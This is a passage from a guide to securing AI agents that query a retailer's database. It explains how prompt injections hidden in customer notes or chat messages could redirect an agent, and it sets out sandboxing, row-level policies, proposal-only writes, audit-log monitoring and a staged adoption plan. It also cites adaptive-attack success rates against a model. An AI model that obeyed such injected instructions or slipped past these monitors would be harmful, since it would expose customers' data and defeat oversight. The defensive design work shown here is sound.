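Most of the scores are also based on documentation. Coder's chief executive notes in TechRadar that people had inferred nearly every entry instead of testing the product. Buyers can verify some of the scores with a program the project provides, which checks a sandbox from inside.

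He also criticises the taxonomy for two omissions. It has no layer for responding when containment fails, such as a kill switch or a way to replace credentials automatically. Its observability layer scores whether logs exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly someone learns of an anomaly. A product could therefore score well even if nobody noticed a break-in for days.

Both criticisms are correct, although any scoring scheme has to leave something out. The retailer can measure the missing parts itself with its test agent, by timing how long an alert takes to reach someone and counting the decoy rows the agent receives before it stops.

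### Three deployments

For each deployment, Podala Narasimha recommends a check that Willison popularised and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of these greatly limits what a prompt injection can do. The table lists controls for the two familiar agents and for one that repairs faulty orders.

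| | Reporting agent | Support agent | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor, no outside network | gVisor, with a proxy to the courier | MicroVM, no outside network |
| Permissions | Reads a masked copy | `get_orders` with per-task logins and a row-level policy | Reads orders and proposes changes |
| Capture point | Native audit log | Native audit log, sent out immediately | Database proxy and native audit log |
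| If the monitor fails | Continues for up to a day | Stops, and staff take over | Proposals wait |

**The reporting agent** needs totals but doesn't need customers' names. An ordinary PostgreSQL replica contains every value in the original, so the retailer needs a separate database for this agent. A scheduled job fills it with orders, replaces customer numbers with keyed codes, and leaves out names, addresses and free-text notes. Leaving out the notes also prevents customers from hiding instructions to the agent in them.

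Someone might still identify a customer from an unusual combination of town, date and product, so the agent has no outside network access. If the agent sends 200 queries a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, it would send a harmful query about once every 500 days. A day without monitoring records is therefore an acceptable risk, unless someone may have disabled the monitor on purpose.

**The support agent** has all three dangerous properties. It reads strangers' messages, looks up customer data and sends replies. Network rules can't remove the last property, because a reply to a customer can itself carry data out. The row-level policy instead limits which data the agent can read, so an injected instruction in customer 48213's chat can expose only that customer's orders.

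**The repair agent** corrects delivery addresses and order statuses. It doesn't need permission to change the `orders` table, because it can write proposals for another service to apply:

```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO repair_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON proposed_changes TO repair_agent;
```

Each proposal names one order and gives the old and new values. The service checks that the old value is still current, saves it so that staff can undo the change, and then updates the order. Because the agent can't edit a proposal after submitting it, it can't alter one that a person has approved. Podala Narasimha similarly recommends that agents that manage servers make changes through a reviewable request.

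People need to approve only the risky changes, such as cancellations. If the agent makes 400 proposals a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing all of them would take more than 13 hours, while reviewing 5% would take 40 minutes. ITWeb pairs this level of autonomy, where the agent acts with approval, with a database login that can write only when a person approves.

The service can change production data, so its code needs careful review, though that code is much smaller than the agent's harness. The service sends each update through a proxy that waits until the log account has stored the record. If the monitor fails, proposals accumulate and the service applies them later, so failing closed delays the retailer's updates but loses no work.

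### An order of adoption for a small team

If the retailer has one database administrator, two developers and no security team, it should first ask whether each task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks. For example, a scheduled query can produce a fixed weekly report.

The team could then proceed in this order:

1. **List every login and token that reaches a database.** ITWeb suggests asking who owns each one, what it can write, when it expires and who reviews the log. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance finding that half of organisations can't say who owns their AI or agent identities.
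2. **Reduce permissions and test a backup.** Give each agent its own login, withdraw broad tokens, set up the row-level policy and restore one backup from a separate account.
3. **Isolate the agents.** Start with a default-deny network and a sandbox that hides credentials, and refuse to run an agent without them.
4. **Record the agents' queries in a separate account.** Use the native audit log, and add regular test queries and a few strict alerts.
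5. **Write and practise the script that stops an agent.**
6. **Add per-task logins and reconciliation.**
7. **Buy a proxy or sensor only where needed.** Of the three agents, only the repair agent needs a proxy.

Permissions and isolation come early in the control set because they work even when nobody is reading alerts, such as at night. A model that better resists prompt injection can't replace them. Anthropic reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in about 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences.

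The retailer can start using some agents before it finishes the list. The reporting agent could start after step 4, the support agent after step 6, and the repair agent only once its proxy works.

Separating duties is hardest in a team this small, because the database administrator may be the only person who understands the logs. An outside IT provider could administer the log account, and a manager at the retailer could approve changes to its rules. The database administrator could still read masked records to investigate a fault, but could not delete them.
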